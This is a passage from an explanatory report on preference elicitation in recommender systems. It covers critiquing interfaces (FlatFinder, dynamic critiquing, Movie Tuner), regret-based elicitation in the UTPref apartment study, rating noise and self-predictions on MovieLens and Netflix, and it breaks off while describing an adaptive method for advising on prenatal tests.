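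It is also unclear why suggestions help. Viappiani and colleagues argue that suggestions lead people to state more preferences, which lets the program find better flats. Among students who missed their favourite flat in the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences in the second search found it, against 45% of the others. However, the group that first got suggestions in its second search stated more preferences in that search, while the other group stated fewer. Many of the students who stated more preferences were therefore probably also getting suggestions for the first time. In the first searches, the two groups stated almost the same number of preferences, 5.30 and 5.44, despite the large gap in accuracy. The suggestions may have helped just by putting the right flat on the screen. That is equally useful to someone looking for a flat, but it wouldn't give the program a better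 model for the next search.

Students in the first group also chose more expensive flats once they saw suggestions, at an average of 613 francs instead of 587. The researchers think the students had discovered features worth paying for. Eight of the ten who changed their choice said the new flat was better, which supports this explanation. A shop could use the same technique to tempt customers into spending more, and sales figures alone would not distinguish this from helping customers find features they value.

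The same research group also used example-critiquing to plan journeys, and a company sold that version as part of a tool for business travellers.

### Who should write the critiques

A compound critique changes several features at once, such as "cheaper and lighter, but with a smaller screen". Early FindMe programs such as Car Navigator always offered the same compound critiques, whatever the user wanted and whatever was in stock (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007, *A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems*). James Reilly, Kevin McCarthy, Lorraine McGinty and Barry Smyth developed a more flexible method called dynamic critiquing. The program compares the current product with those that remain, finds combinations of differences that occur often, and offers some of them as buttons. If many of the remaining laptops are cheaper and heavier, for example, the user might see a "cheaper but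 heavier" button. The buttons show people which trade-offs are available, and each one leads to at least one product.

McCarthy, McGinty and colleagues tested dynamic critiquing in a large user study, *On the Evaluation of Dynamic Critiquing* (2005), but researchers still disagree about whether compound critiques lead to better choices and shorter searches. Some of the evidence against ready-made critiques comes from Li Chen's thesis, *User Decision Improvement and Trust Building in Product Recommender Systems* (2008), which is based on nine experiments, most of them with real users. Chen and her supervisor, Pearl Pu, compared dynamic critiquing with a system that let users compose their own critiques. When people composed their own critiques, they chose more accurately, spent less mental effort and were more confident in their choices.

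Those two systems also differed in how many products they showed at a time, which could explain part of the result. Chen and Pu examined this separately and found that showing several products instead of one significantly improved accuracy, especially in the first round, and reduced effort in later rounds. This makes sense because a larger selection is more likely to include a suitable product and lets people start from the one closest to what they want.

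A hybrid system that offered ready-made critiques and also let users compose their own performed best on users' confidence in their choices and their intention to return. Chen found that it worked well for people from both Eastern and Western cultures. Confidence and intentions are weaker evidence than accuracy, since people can be confident in a poor choice and may never come back to a site they liked. Still, the results suggest that ready-made critiques are more useful as an addition to users' own critiques than as a replacement.

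### How much effort people will accept

The effort that critiquing saves matters only if people find the remaining effort worthwhile. Pommeranz and colleagues asked people to express their preferences about holidays in several ways, including ratings, emotional reactions and sorting. People liked the methods that demanded little thought, but among methods that let them express more, effort did not predict how much they liked a method. In a second experiment, people's willingness to give details depended on how well they knew an item and what they thought of it. In the third, people valued being able to explore how their interests and preferences affected the results, but resisted extra effort when it seemed unnecessary.

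People therefore don't seem to object to effort itself. This is more encouraging for critiquing, where people comment only when they see something they want to change, than for programs that insist on difficult trade-offs. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a study by Aloysius and colleagues in which people either rated the importance of each attribute or compared attributes in pairs. The comparisons made people less willing to accept the program, because they felt more torn and thought its advice was less accurate. Follow-up comparisons like those proposed for purchasing and course allocation could have the same effect, even when they improve the final decision.

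Using what people liked in the past could reduce the effort further. Rana, Sanner and colleagues tested this in *User Experience and The Role of Personalization in Critiquing-Based Conversational Recommendation* (2023) with 228 participants, mostly students at the University of Toronto. Each participant picked ten restaurants they might like, then looked for a restaurant for an invented occasion, such as a formal lunch with a client. In each of five rounds, they saw three restaurants and could ask for a different price, cuisine, category or distance. The program chose among the restaurants that satisfied these critiques, at random for half the participants and by similarity to their ten picks for the other half.

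| Result | Random choice among matches | Personalised choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who reached a dead end with no matching restaurant | 46.5% | 35.1% |
| Average round in which their final choice appeared | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Found their final choice moderately or extremely suitable | 78% | 85% |
| Were moderately or extremely interested in using the system again | 59% | 68% |

Personalisation helped people find a restaurant sooner, but the time saved was significant only in searches where the program never ran short of matches. It did not significantly reduce the number of critiques people made. Random choice is easy to beat, and ranking the matching restaurants by popularity would have been a harder test. The time savings also don't account for the work of choosing ten restaurants at the start, which both groups had to do. A shop that already has a customer's purchase history can skip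 that step.

Many people in the trial complained about having to look through lists of 112 cuisines and 37 categories. Others felt that repeated dead ends forced them to compromise. By the fourth round, about 40 of the 114 people in each group left their criteria unchanged, compared with 6 in one group and 13 in the other in the first round. Everyone had to complete all five rounds, so some of these people had probably already found a restaurant.

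### Why shops chose filters and purchase histories

Most online shops let customers filter products by price, brand or size, and recommend products based on what people have bought or viewed. Filtering resembles critiquing, except that customers state what they want without responding to an example. Rana and colleagues designed their non-personalised program to copy existing filter interfaces. Filters are easy to add to an ordinary product database and give customers a sense of control.

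Critiquing required more work from the shop. For each new catalogue, Burke and his colleagues had to decide what customers were trying to achieve, which goals mattered most and what made two products similar. They still wrote these settings by hand in 1999. Some searches also took more than ten minutes when they first connected the program to a standard database. They fixed this by searching only for close matches and dropping the least important condition whenever too few products came back.

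Collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar tastes have liked, needs no product descriptions. Burke considered this its greatest strength, especially for films and music, where taste is hard to reduce to a list of features. Amazon and the music shop CDNow were already using recommenders by 1999. Early collaborative systems asked people for ratings, but designers worried about the burden on users and began to infer ratings from purchases and time spent on a page instead.

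Systems that asked for a full utility function had the opposite problem. Tête-à-Tête, a shopping program, made users choose a preference function for each feature, and the website PersonaLogic gave them a detailed questionnaire. Burke thought specifying a complete utility function might suit a technical buyer with specific requirements but would overwhelm a casual shopper. Critiquing required much less input, though still more than collaborative filtering.

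Collaborative filtering struggles with new customers and new products, and it may keep recommending steakhouses for some time to someone who has become a vegetarian, whereas a critique takes effect immediately. A shop can also use critiques to find gaps in its stock, if many customers ask for the same change and find nothing.

These are documented reasons why critiquing took a lot of work and the alternatives took little, but they don't show that any particular shop compared the methods and rejected critiquing. Other explanations are conjecture. Critiques may be worthwhile mainly for rare, expensive purchases with a few clear features, such as flats and laptops, whereas much online shopping is for cheap or familiar things. The short sessions on Entree fit this idea but don't test it. Shops may also prefer to control the order in which customers see products so they can promote the most profitable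 ones.

### Critiques in ordinary language

Language models could remove some of this work. Instead of searching through 112 cuisines, a user could write "like this, but quieter, and nothing too spicy for my parents". Rana and colleagues suggested combining critiques, personalisation and a language model in this way. A model could also extract product features from written descriptions. Burke's team did this for wine reviews using lists of flavours and adjectives they compiled themselves. Their program would record "a lovely fragrant explosion of cherry and raspberry" as a large quantity of each fruit and two words of praise.

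An assistant that understood language better would still have to help people decide what to give up when no restaurant satisfies every critique. An assistant that acted only on the first request could also miss preferences that people state later, even if it understood that request perfectly. Visitors to FlatFinder who saw suggestions stated an average of 1.5 further preferences after their first search.

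The 2025 experiments with language models in auctions and course allocation provide little evidence on this problem, because the researchers fixed the simulated people's preferences in advance. Such simulations can test how well a model interprets a description, but not whether people discover new preferences when they see an example. Testing that would require giving real people a real choice to make, as in the FlatFinder trials, and comparing an assistant that shows varied examples early with one that asks questions first.

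## The UTPref apartment study

Unlike critiquing programs, which let people say whatever they like about an example, regret-based programs choose the questions. The tests of regret-based programs described so far used simulated people. In the UTPref study, 40 real users answered such questions in a program that helped University of Toronto students find an apartment to rent. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) asked whether the method found good apartments and whether people understood and accepted minimax regret, the rule that limits the worst-case loss. They also asked whether questions that follow the theory strictly give more accurate results.

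### Nine attributes in seven groups

The students looked for an apartment among 100 listings from a student housing database, each with nine attributes. The simplest utility function would score every attribute separately and add up the scores. That fails when attributes interact. A parking space, for example, may matter only to someone who lives far from campus. UTPref therefore used a generalised additive model, which scores small groups of attributes together and lets the groups overlap. With seven groups, the utility of an apartment x is

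u(x) = λ₁s₁(x) + λ₂s₂(x) + … + λ₇s₇(x),

where each s depends only on the attributes in one group and each λ sets how much that group counts.

Overlapping groups make it harder to ask meaningful questions. Suppose one group contains parking and distance, and another contains distance and rent. An apartment near campus with a total utility of 10 might get 6 from the first group and 4 from the second, or 9 and 1. Moving three points from the second group to the first for every nearby apartment changes no totals, so nobody could say which split is right. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012, first presented in 2007), Braziunas and Boutilier solved this by fixing the neighbouring attributes at reference levels. The program can then ask about parking and distance while holding the rent at, say, $900.

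They proposed four types of question, shown here with invented details.

| Type | Example | What a yes means |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparison | At a rent of $900, is near campus without parking better than far away with parking? | The first combination has the higher local value |
| Local bound | At a rent of $900, is near campus without parking better than a 60% chance of the best combination of distance and parking and a 40% chance of the worst? | Its local value is at least 0.6 |
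| Anchor comparison | Is a standard apartment with the best distance and parking better than a standard apartment with the best kitchen and laundry? | The first apartment has the higher utility |
| Anchor bound | Is a standard apartment with the best distance and parking better than a 60% chance of the best apartment imaginable and a 40% chance of the worst? | Its utility is at least 0.6 |

Local questions involve few attributes because people struggle to compare options that differ on more than five or six, according to research that Braziunas and Boutilier cite. Anchor questions involve whole apartments, but only one group of attributes differs from the reference levels. These questions put the seven groups on a common scale. A complete scale would require 14 exact utilities, but the program doesn't need all of them.

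UTPref chose each question using the rule that had worked best in the car-rental simulations, which asked only about features of the current recommendation or its worst rival. It kept asking questions until the maximum regret reached zero or the student was happy to stop.

### Results with students

According to Boutilier's (2014) university lecture slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, the students answered between 8 and 40 questions, so some gave fewer answers than the 14 numbers needed just to set the scale. They then searched the whole database and picked the ten or so apartments they liked best, which almost always included the recommended one. When the recommended apartment wasn't their favourite, they usually valued the favourite only slightly more. Answering the questions took about a third as long as the search.

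A random apartment would be in a student's top ten only about 10% of the time, so the questions clearly conveyed useful information. The students also chose from the listings themselves, so the check didn't depend on UTPref's model of their preferences being right. But the top ten is a lenient target. The FlatFinder trial, with the same numbers of students and listings, counted only a student's favourite as a success. The UTPref study also didn't compare UTPref with another recommender, so it is unclear how much of its success came from minimax regret. A program that filtered the listings by rent and distance might also have picked a top-ten apartment fairly often.

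The order of the tasks matters too. By the time they searched the database, the students had answered many questions about apartments and seen a recommendation, either of which could have influenced what they liked. Boutilier's slides describe an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60–120% more than the others. If an irrelevant number can change bids that much, a program's recommendation could probably move an apartment into a student's top ten. Asking half the students to search first would have tested this.

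The time comparison is also hard to interpret. Picking ten favourites takes more work than accepting one recommendation, which favours UTPref, but the students had already practised thinking about what they wanted when they began to search, which favours searching. The advantage of asking questions should grow with the size of the database, since reading 1,000 listings takes about ten times as long as reading 100.

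Students said they were comfortable with the questions and with minimax regret. In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, a talk given while the study was under review, Boutilier (2009) adds that people found some types of question more acceptable than others, but doesn't say which. Before the study, he and Braziunas expected comparisons to be easier than bounds, because people have to imagine a gamble between apartments to answer a bound question. They thought anchor comparisons would usually be much easier than anchor bounds.

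Boutilier also reported in his talk that purely additive models were not realistic, but that the methods needed to question people correctly about overlapping groups were "overkill". For a choice among 100 apartments, a designer could apparently keep the groups and ask simpler questions that don't hold the neighbouring attributes fixed. This might not hold where small errors in utility change the decision, as they do in the stroke example.

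### One wrong answer

UTPref treated each answer as a constraint and discarded every utility function that violated it. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) say the main limitation of regret-based methods is that they have difficulty handling wrong answers.

Suppose a student cares only about rent and travel time, and would pay w dollars a month to make the journey one minute shorter. In the program, w can be 2, 7, 12 or 17. The table shows how much she would lose each month by renting each apartment instead of the best one for her.

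| Apartment | Rent | Minutes | Loss if w = 2 | Loss if w = 7 | Loss if w = 12 | Loss if w = 17 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800 | 40 | $0 | $20 | $90 | $210 | $80 |
| B | $850 | 30 | $30 | $0 | $20 | $90 | $35 |
| C | $950 | 20 | $110 | $30 | $0 | $20 | $40 |
| D | $1,100 | 10 | $240 | $110 | $30 | $0 | $95 |

Apartment B has the smallest maximum regret, $90, which occurs when it is compared with D. The program prompts her to choose between the two. Her true w is 2, so she should choose B, but she mixes up the two rents and chooses D. Only a w of 17 fits that answer. The program recommends D, reports a maximum regret of zero and stops, although D is $240 a month worse for her than A.

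With more possible values of w, the program would have asked more questions, but they wouldn't have exposed the mistake because, as Viappiani and Boutilier point out, the rival is always the best option under some utility function the program hasn't ruled out. The student can look at D and refuse it, but the program can't bring back the values it has discarded.

An older method called UTA handles a person's contradictory answers by finding the utility function that violates them least. That helps only if the person has given enough answers to contradict each other, and here the person has given just one.

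### Allowing for mistakes

In the Bayesian version that Viappiani and Boutilier analyse, an answer changes the probability of each utility function instead of eliminating some of them. Suppose the four values of w are equally likely at first and the student gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. After she says D, the probability that w is 17 rises to 75%, and the probability of each other value falls to about 8%. Apartment C now has the lowest expected loss, at $27 against $32 for D. The program would recommend C if it had to stop, but more questions would still be worthwhile.

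If the program repeats the question and she now says B, the two answers cancel out and all four values are equally likely again. If she then prefers A to C and A to B, the probability that w is 2 reaches 88% and the program recommends A, having needed three more questions to recover from one misreading.

But if the listing itself is confusing and she says D again, the program assigns 96% probability to the wrong value. Some errors are also systematic. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, argues that standard elicitation can fail because people often don't judge gambles by expected utility. Suppose a combination of distance and parking has a local value of 0.8 to a student, but a 90% chance feels to her like 71%. She will choose that combination over a 90% chance of the best one, and the program will infer that its local value is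 at least 0.9. Random-error models don't correct for this, but direct comparisons avoid it because they involve no gambles.

### Recommendations that double as questions

A program that shows a student several apartments and asks for her favourite has two aims. At least one apartment should suit her, in case she stops there, and her choice should be informative. If the program already has a good guess, filling the screen with similar apartments could meet the first aim, but her choice would reveal little. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the program doesn't have to trade one aim for the other if people choose correctly, because the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best question of that size, judged by how much it improves the next recommendation.

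In the example, B and C have the lowest average losses before the program has asked anything. If the student could choose between them, her average loss would be $12.50. With A and C it would be only $10, even though A on its own is much worse than B, because A suits students who hardly mind travelling and C suits the rest. A and C also make an excellent question, since no other pair would leave a smaller average loss after the answer. If she chooses A, w is 2 or 7, and if she chooses C, it is 12 or 17. In both cases the apartment she chose is the best next recommendation.

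The proof has two steps. First, a set is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation, because the program can always recommend the item the person picks. Second, any question can be turned into a set of recommendations by replacing each item with whatever the program would recommend if the person chose that item. Someone choosing freely from the new set does at least as well as someone who is given those recommendations, so the new set is at least as valuable as the original question, and no question can beat the best set.

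Apartments B and C illustrate the second step. Choosing between them separates the values of w exactly as choosing between A and C does, so the two questions are equally informative. But if the user chooses B, the program would recommend A, so replacing B with A gives the better set.

The result also holds for minimax regret. After a choice between A and C, the maximum regret is at most $20, whereas the earlier rule's question about B and D can leave it at $30. Viappiani and Boutilier found their results robust to two kinds of noise, a constant error rate and a logit model in which people make more mistakes between similar options. Without noise, showing another item can never make a set worse, but with noise it can, because a person might mistakenly pick the extra item over a better one.

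The theorem covers only choices between whole items, only one question ahead, and doesn't account for how hard those choices are. The local questions in UTPref were meant to spare people from comparing several apartments on all nine attributes. If people make many more mistakes when comparing whole apartments, a narrower question could be more useful in practice, even though its options aren't apartments they could rent.

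### Further tests and extensions

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their sets on simulated users. The closest evidence from real people is Viappiani's earlier work on FlatFinder, where showing suggestions alongside the best matches probably helped students find the flat they wanted. FlatFinder chose its suggestions by a different rule, so the trial supports varied sets more than it supports Viappiani and Boutilier's way of choosing them. *Choice based preference elicitation for collaborative filtering recommender systems* (2014) describes a user study of another system that asks people to choose between items. That system builds its questions from patterns in many other users' ratings and doesn't calculate regret.

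In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) develop the mathematics further for large databases whose items have many attributes. They again have the user repeatedly pick a favourite. More attributes make the utility function harder to learn. They also make each choice harder for a person, who, unlike a simulated user, can get tired or confused.

Boutilier later addressed another weakness of programs like UTPref, their fixed vocabulary. Two car buyers may both care about safety, but one may define it by airbags and crash ratings and the other by brakes and tyres. In his 2009 talk he proposed letting people name a feature they care about and then asking them whether particular cars have it. The program learns only as much of the definition as the decision requires. If no safe car could be the best choice anyway, it can skip questions about what "safe" means.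 He tested this on randomly generated problems with simulated users, who knew their own definitions from the start.

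## Film ratings at MovieLens and Netflix

The UTPref students answered up to 40 questions each, while film services have asked millions of people one short question: how good was this film? In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 customers for a contest to predict ratings. MovieLens, a free recommender run by a research group at the University of Minnesota, has collected tens of millions more. A service can also ask someone to rate the same film twice, which lets researchers measure response noise directly.

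### Rating the same film twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes an early film recommender run by email at the telecoms laboratory Bellcore. Users received a list of 500 films and scored the ones they had seen from 1 to 10, rating 183 on average. The researchers asked 100 early users to go through the same list again six weeks after their first ratings, and 22 did. Three had evidently sent copies of their old answers. For the other 19, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This probably overstates how reliable ratings are, because only a few people from an already keen group volunteered to rate the films again.

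A much larger set of repeat ratings comes from MovieLens, where members rate films from half a star to five stars. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 1,444 cases in which a member rated a film again at least 30 days later, and typically three years later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.86, but only 49% of the pairs were identical. By comparison, Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, calculated that two MovieLens members give the same film the same rating 34% of the time.

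Most of the changes must have been small, given the high correlation. When Chen and colleagues ranked each member's films by rating, the old and new rankings agreed 86% of the time. If the errors were independent, each ranking would be wrong about 8% of the time, roughly the rate estimated for Wharton students comparing course schedules. Some of these changes are not errors, since tastes can change in three years.

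Asking users to rate films again can reduce the noise in their ratings. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) used repeat ratings to clean up existing data and found that recommendations became significantly more accurate. They also studied the gains from repeating only some of the ratings, since few users would rate hundreds of films twice.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that people's ratings move towards a predicted rating shown on the screen, although users can detect manipulated predictions. Asking people to rate a film again does not remove this bias if the prediction is shown every time. Suppose a member would give a film three stars, but the website predicts four and she enters three and a half. The website's measured error falls from one star to half a star although the prediction is no better, and the inflated rating then feeds into later predictions.

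### How noise limits accuracy

Even a recommender that knew exactly what someone thought of a film could not predict the random part of their rating. Suppose a person's settled opinions of films have a standard deviation of one star, and each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 stars. The variance of the opinions is 1 and the variance of the noise is about 0.2, so the variance of the ratings is 1.2. Then

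correlation between two ratings of the same films = 1 / 1.2 = 0.83,

highest possible correlation between predictions and ratings = 1 / √1.2 = 0.91.

The second figure is the square root of the first. It is higher because both ratings contain noise, while a perfect prediction contains none. Hill and colleagues derived the same limit of 0.91 from their repeat ratings. In the example, a perfect recommender would still have a mean squared error of 0.2, or a typical error of 0.45 stars. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a user study at a commercial film website, calls this lowest achievable error the "magic barrier".

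The limit is accurate only if its assumptions hold. People who remember their first score will repeat it, which makes ratings look more reliable than they are. A real change of taste between the two ratings makes them look less reliable.

Actual recommenders fall well short of the limit. The best method Hill and colleagues tried achieved a correlation of 0.62 with users' ratings, against 0.22 for two well-known film critics. Three decades later, the best recommender Chen and colleagues built reached 0.59. The two results are not directly comparable, because the later test mostly used films that MovieLens had already predicted the member would like, and ratings are harder to predict when they vary less. Noise explains only part of the shortfall in either case, and the recommenders also lacked information about what people wanted.

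### Movie Tuner

Critiques are one source of that information. Jesse Vig, working with Shilad Sen and John Riedl, added them to MovieLens in July 2010 with a feature called Movie Tuner. A member looking at *Pulp Fiction* could ask for a similar film that had "more action" or was "less violent". Movie Tuner used more than 1,500 tags, short labels members had attached to films, instead of a few fixed buttons like Entree's.

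A tag shows that someone considered a film violent, but not how violent it is compared with others. Vig (2010) reports in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* that the team therefore asked members to score, from 1 to 5, how well the tag described the film in over 50,000 film-tag pairs. They used these scores to train a program that estimated the rest from members' ratings, tags and reviews. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.85 points, a lot on a five-point scale, so some films it listed as less violent than others probably weren't.

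The screen showed a handful of tags, and members could type in others. One version picked the tags most relevant to the film, and another picked those that best divided similar films. After a member made a critique, the program showed similar films that satisfied it, as Entree did with restaurants.

In the first three weeks, 1,600 people saw Movie Tuner and 700 of them made 7,000 critiques, an average of ten each. The full field trial ran for seven weeks and covered 2,531 users. A large minority of people will evidently use optional critiques, even for a decision as minor as choosing a film. But the early counts include people trying out a new feature, and they don't show whether anyone found a better film. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so it could not record what people watched next.

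Vig also wanted members to be able to correct what the recommender had concluded about them. He gives the example of Fred, who has given high ratings to many zombie films that he saw as a child and no longer likes. Rating more old films would not help Fred, but he could fix the problem by saying that he had lost interest in zombies.

### Asking people to predict their own ratings

MovieLens asked members even more directly from March 2023 to May 2024. In a row on its homepage, it named a film and asked whether they had seen it. Those who hadn't could say how they expected to rate it and how sure they were. Aridor and colleagues (2024) published the answers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. Chen and colleagues compared the expectations with members' later ratings and found 551 expectations, from 277 members, that were followed by a rating at least a day later.

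| Prediction of the member's later rating | Correlation | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own expectation | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Recommender based on similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Model combining all the recommenders | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Members predicted their own ratings better than any of the recommenders did, although their lead over Chen and colleagues' two models in ranking films was not statistically significant. Adding members' predictions to the combined model reduced its mean squared error by 26%. Adding how sure members felt improved the model little.

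People might have rated films to match the expectations they had already given. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 cases in which members had forgotten, or failed to report, that they had already rated the film, typically about four years earlier. Members' expectations still correlated at 0.67 with these old ratings, which the expectations could not have influenced. The recommenders did at least as well on these films, at around 0.70. Most of the films were older and very widely rated, so there was plenty of data about them.

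Members ignored 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts that MovieLens showed them. That figure exaggerates their reluctance, because the average member saw the prompt 134 times and may often have scrolled past without reading it. About 14% of members gave at least one expectation, but members stated an expectation for fewer than 1% of prompts. Even if every answer reduced the error by 26%, the average reduction across all prompts would be only about a quarter of one per cent. The question is therefore more useful for helping a member choose between a few films than for improving recommendations for everybody.

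### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

Netflix instead simplified the question, replacing its five-star scale with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in April 2017. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, said that thumbs had produced 200% more ratings than stars in a test the previous year. Netflix explained that many customers mistook the stars for a public review score, like those on shopping websites, when they were a prediction of how much that customer would like a title. With thumbs, it said, people understood that they were teaching the program about their taste.

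Rating with thumbs is barely faster than rating with stars. Sparling and Sen had 348 volunteers rate films and product reviews on four scales. Films took an average of 3.1 seconds each with a "like" button, 3.9 with thumbs, 4.1 with stars and 5.1 with a 100-point slider. The difference between thumbs and stars was not statistically significant. The volunteers also rated only slightly more of the items with thumbs (73.9%) than with stars (69.5%). But they had already agreed to fill in a survey, whereas Netflix customers had to decide whether to rate anything at all. The threefold increase at Netflix probably had more to do with a change in what customers thought they were being asked than with how easy it was to answer.

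A thumb also carries less information, at most 1 bit compared with up to 2.3 bits for a five-star rating. Three thumbs could therefore in principle provide more information than one star rating. The value of the extra steps depends on whether people use them. According to Sparling and Sen, ratings of two, three and four stars made up only 5% of the total when YouTube gave up stars, and little information was lost. On Netflix, a thumbs-up could not distinguish a pleasant film from a favourite, so the company added a double thumbs-up in 2022.

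Yellin said another reason for the change was that Netflix had come to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because the two often differed. Customers would give a serious documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, then watch the comedy far more often.

### What people watch and what they endorse

Viewing records require no effort from the customer, grow with every film watched and include people who never rate anything. They can also reflect real interest. Hill and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight people read 8,000 messages in internet discussion groups, and the time they spent on a message was strongly correlated with their rating of it. Ratings have their own bias if people score the films they think they ought to like.

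But the comedy and the documentary may both reveal something true about a viewer's preferences. Someone can be too tired for the documentary on most evenings and still be glad to have watched it, while someone else can watch three episodes in a row and wish they had gone to bed. A program that counts hours will recommend more of what each of them already watches. Netflix has some reason to care about regret, since its customers can cancel, but cancellation is a slow and crude signal about any particular film.

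Viewing records also depend partly on what the recommender shows people. Chen and colleagues quote Netflix's 2015 estimate that its recommender influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed. They also cite a field experiment on MovieLens by Aridor and colleagues, in which recommendations changed what members expected of films and what they watched. A film that Netflix puts at the top of the screen will gain viewers whether or not it suits them better than one further down, much as displaying a predicted rating moves people's ratings towards it.

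The clearest comparison of engagement with stated preference comes from social media. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues surveyed about 800 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, largely by predicting clicks, replies and likes, and the newest posts from accounts the person followed. They asked people how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

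Of the political posts chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the newest political posts. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts. Engagement therefore predicted what people wanted reasonably well in general, but poorly when posts provoked them into reacting. Films provoke fewer angry replies, so the difference between engagement and what people want may be smaller on Netflix or take a different form.

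Milli and colleagues also ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people fewer posts from the other side. Someone who thinks people should encounter opposing views would not see that as a clear improvement, even though the users had asked for it.

A service can combine the two kinds of evidence by asking a few people and predicting everyone else's answers. YouTube described such a system in 2021. It surveyed some viewers about whether a video had been worth their time, trained a model on their replies and used the model's predictions in its recommendations. This means far fewer people have to be asked, but the MovieLens results suggest that it also loses some of the information that asking everyone would provide. Asking members what they expected of a particular film made Chen and colleagues' model more accurate, but giving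 it their earlier expectations about other films, including similar ones, did not detectably improve its accuracy.

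## Choosing a prenatal test

A pregnant woman deciding whether to have a prenatal test has often never faced the decision before, so a program that advises her can't learn from her past choices the way a film service learns from hundreds of one person's ratings. It must ask her questions or use information about other women. Chajewska and colleagues combined the two in an adaptive method that chooses the question with the highest value of information, and tested it on this decision.

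In the 1990s, two tests could diagnose Down's syndrome before birth. Amniocentesis uses a sample of the fluid around the fetus, and chorionic villus sampling (CVS) uses a sample of the placenta. CVS gives a result earlier in the pregnancy. Either test can cause a miscarriage, and Chajewska and colleagues used a model in which the risk was higher for CVS. A woman with a positive result had to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both miscarriage and termination could reduce her chances of conceiving again. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so doctors commonly recommended testing for all women over 35.

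A simplified calculation shows why one age limit can't suit everyone. Suppose a test causes a miscarriage in 5 of every 1,000 pregnancies, and the woman would end the pregnancy after a positive result. Let m, d and t be the utility she would lose, compared with having a healthy baby, through a miscarriage, the birth of a child with Down's syndrome and a termination. If her chance of carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome is r, testing has the higher expected utility when, approximately,

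r × (d − t) > 0.005 × m.

A woman with m = 0.4 and d − t = 0.3 should have the test only if r is above 6.7 in 1,000. For a woman with m = 0.2 and d − t = 0.5, the threshold is 2 in 1,000. At age 36, r is about 4 in 1,000, according to The Hospitalist's *Tool Helps Women Make Decision About Invasive Prenatal Screening*, so the first woman should decline the test and the second should have it. If a woman would rather raise a child with Down's syndrome than end the pregnancy, d − t is negative and the test isn't worth its risk at any age, unless she values knowing in advance.

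A full model needs far more than three numbers, because the value of one feature of an outcome can depend on the others. For example, most women would like to conceive again after a miscarriage, but a woman with a healthy baby may not want another. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, counted 66 outcomes even after removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers had managed about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would take almost seven hours. Interviewers also said that inconsistent answers became much more likely after the first few questions, as fatigue set in.

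### Grouping women by their best strategy

An earlier method avoided the long interview by identifying which group of previous patients a woman resembled. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998), Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues used interviews in which Miriam Kuppermann of the University of California, San Francisco, had recorded 70 women's utility functions, 55 of them complete. The simplified model had 22 outcomes and 18 strategies, such as having CVS first and amniocentesis only if the result was positive.

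The program grouped women together if each would lose little by following another's best strategy, so women in the same group could have very different utilities. Only four of the 18 strategies were best for anyone. Having no test suited women who were relatively untroubled by the possibility of having a child with Down's syndrome, and another strategy suited women who very much wanted to avoid it. Some women had the same best strategy at every age, while for others it changed as the risk rose.

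The program then built a tree of simple questions to place a new patient in a group. For each question, she either said which of two outcomes she preferred or answered a standard gamble with fixed odds. The program avoided cut-offs very close to recorded utilities, because women near the cut-off would find the question hard. A teenager had to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five.

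The questions differed by age because the risks did. A teenager is so unlikely to carry a fetus with Down's syndrome that only an extreme attitude to having an affected child could justify a test, so her question tree began with that attitude and returned to it with different odds. The tree for a 45-year-old depended more on her attitudes to abortion and miscarriage. The method could not estimate how much a woman might lose by accepting its advice.

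### The adaptive algorithm

In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues replaced the groups with a probability distribution over utility functions, which let the program estimate that loss. The program works in five steps.

1. The program starts with a prior, the distribution it has learned from other women's utility functions.
2. It gives each outcome its average utility under the current distribution. It then works backwards from the outcomes to the first choice of test, to find the strategy with the highest expected utility.
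3. It estimates the expected loss from this strategy by drawing many utility functions at random from the distribution and finding the best strategy for each. If the expected loss is below the threshold, the program stops and gives its recommendation.
4. Otherwise, it finds the question with the highest value of information. Each question is a standard gamble with fixed odds, and the program considers only odds at which two strategies tie.
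5. It removes the utilities that the woman's answer rules out, recalculates the averages and returns to the second step.

Suppose the prior for one outcome's utility is a bell curve centred on 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, cut off at 0 and 1, which makes the average 0.59. If the program asks whether the utility is above 0.50, a yes raises the average to 0.69 and a no lowers it to 0.37. The next question may well be about a different outcome, unlike in an ordinary standard gamble interview.

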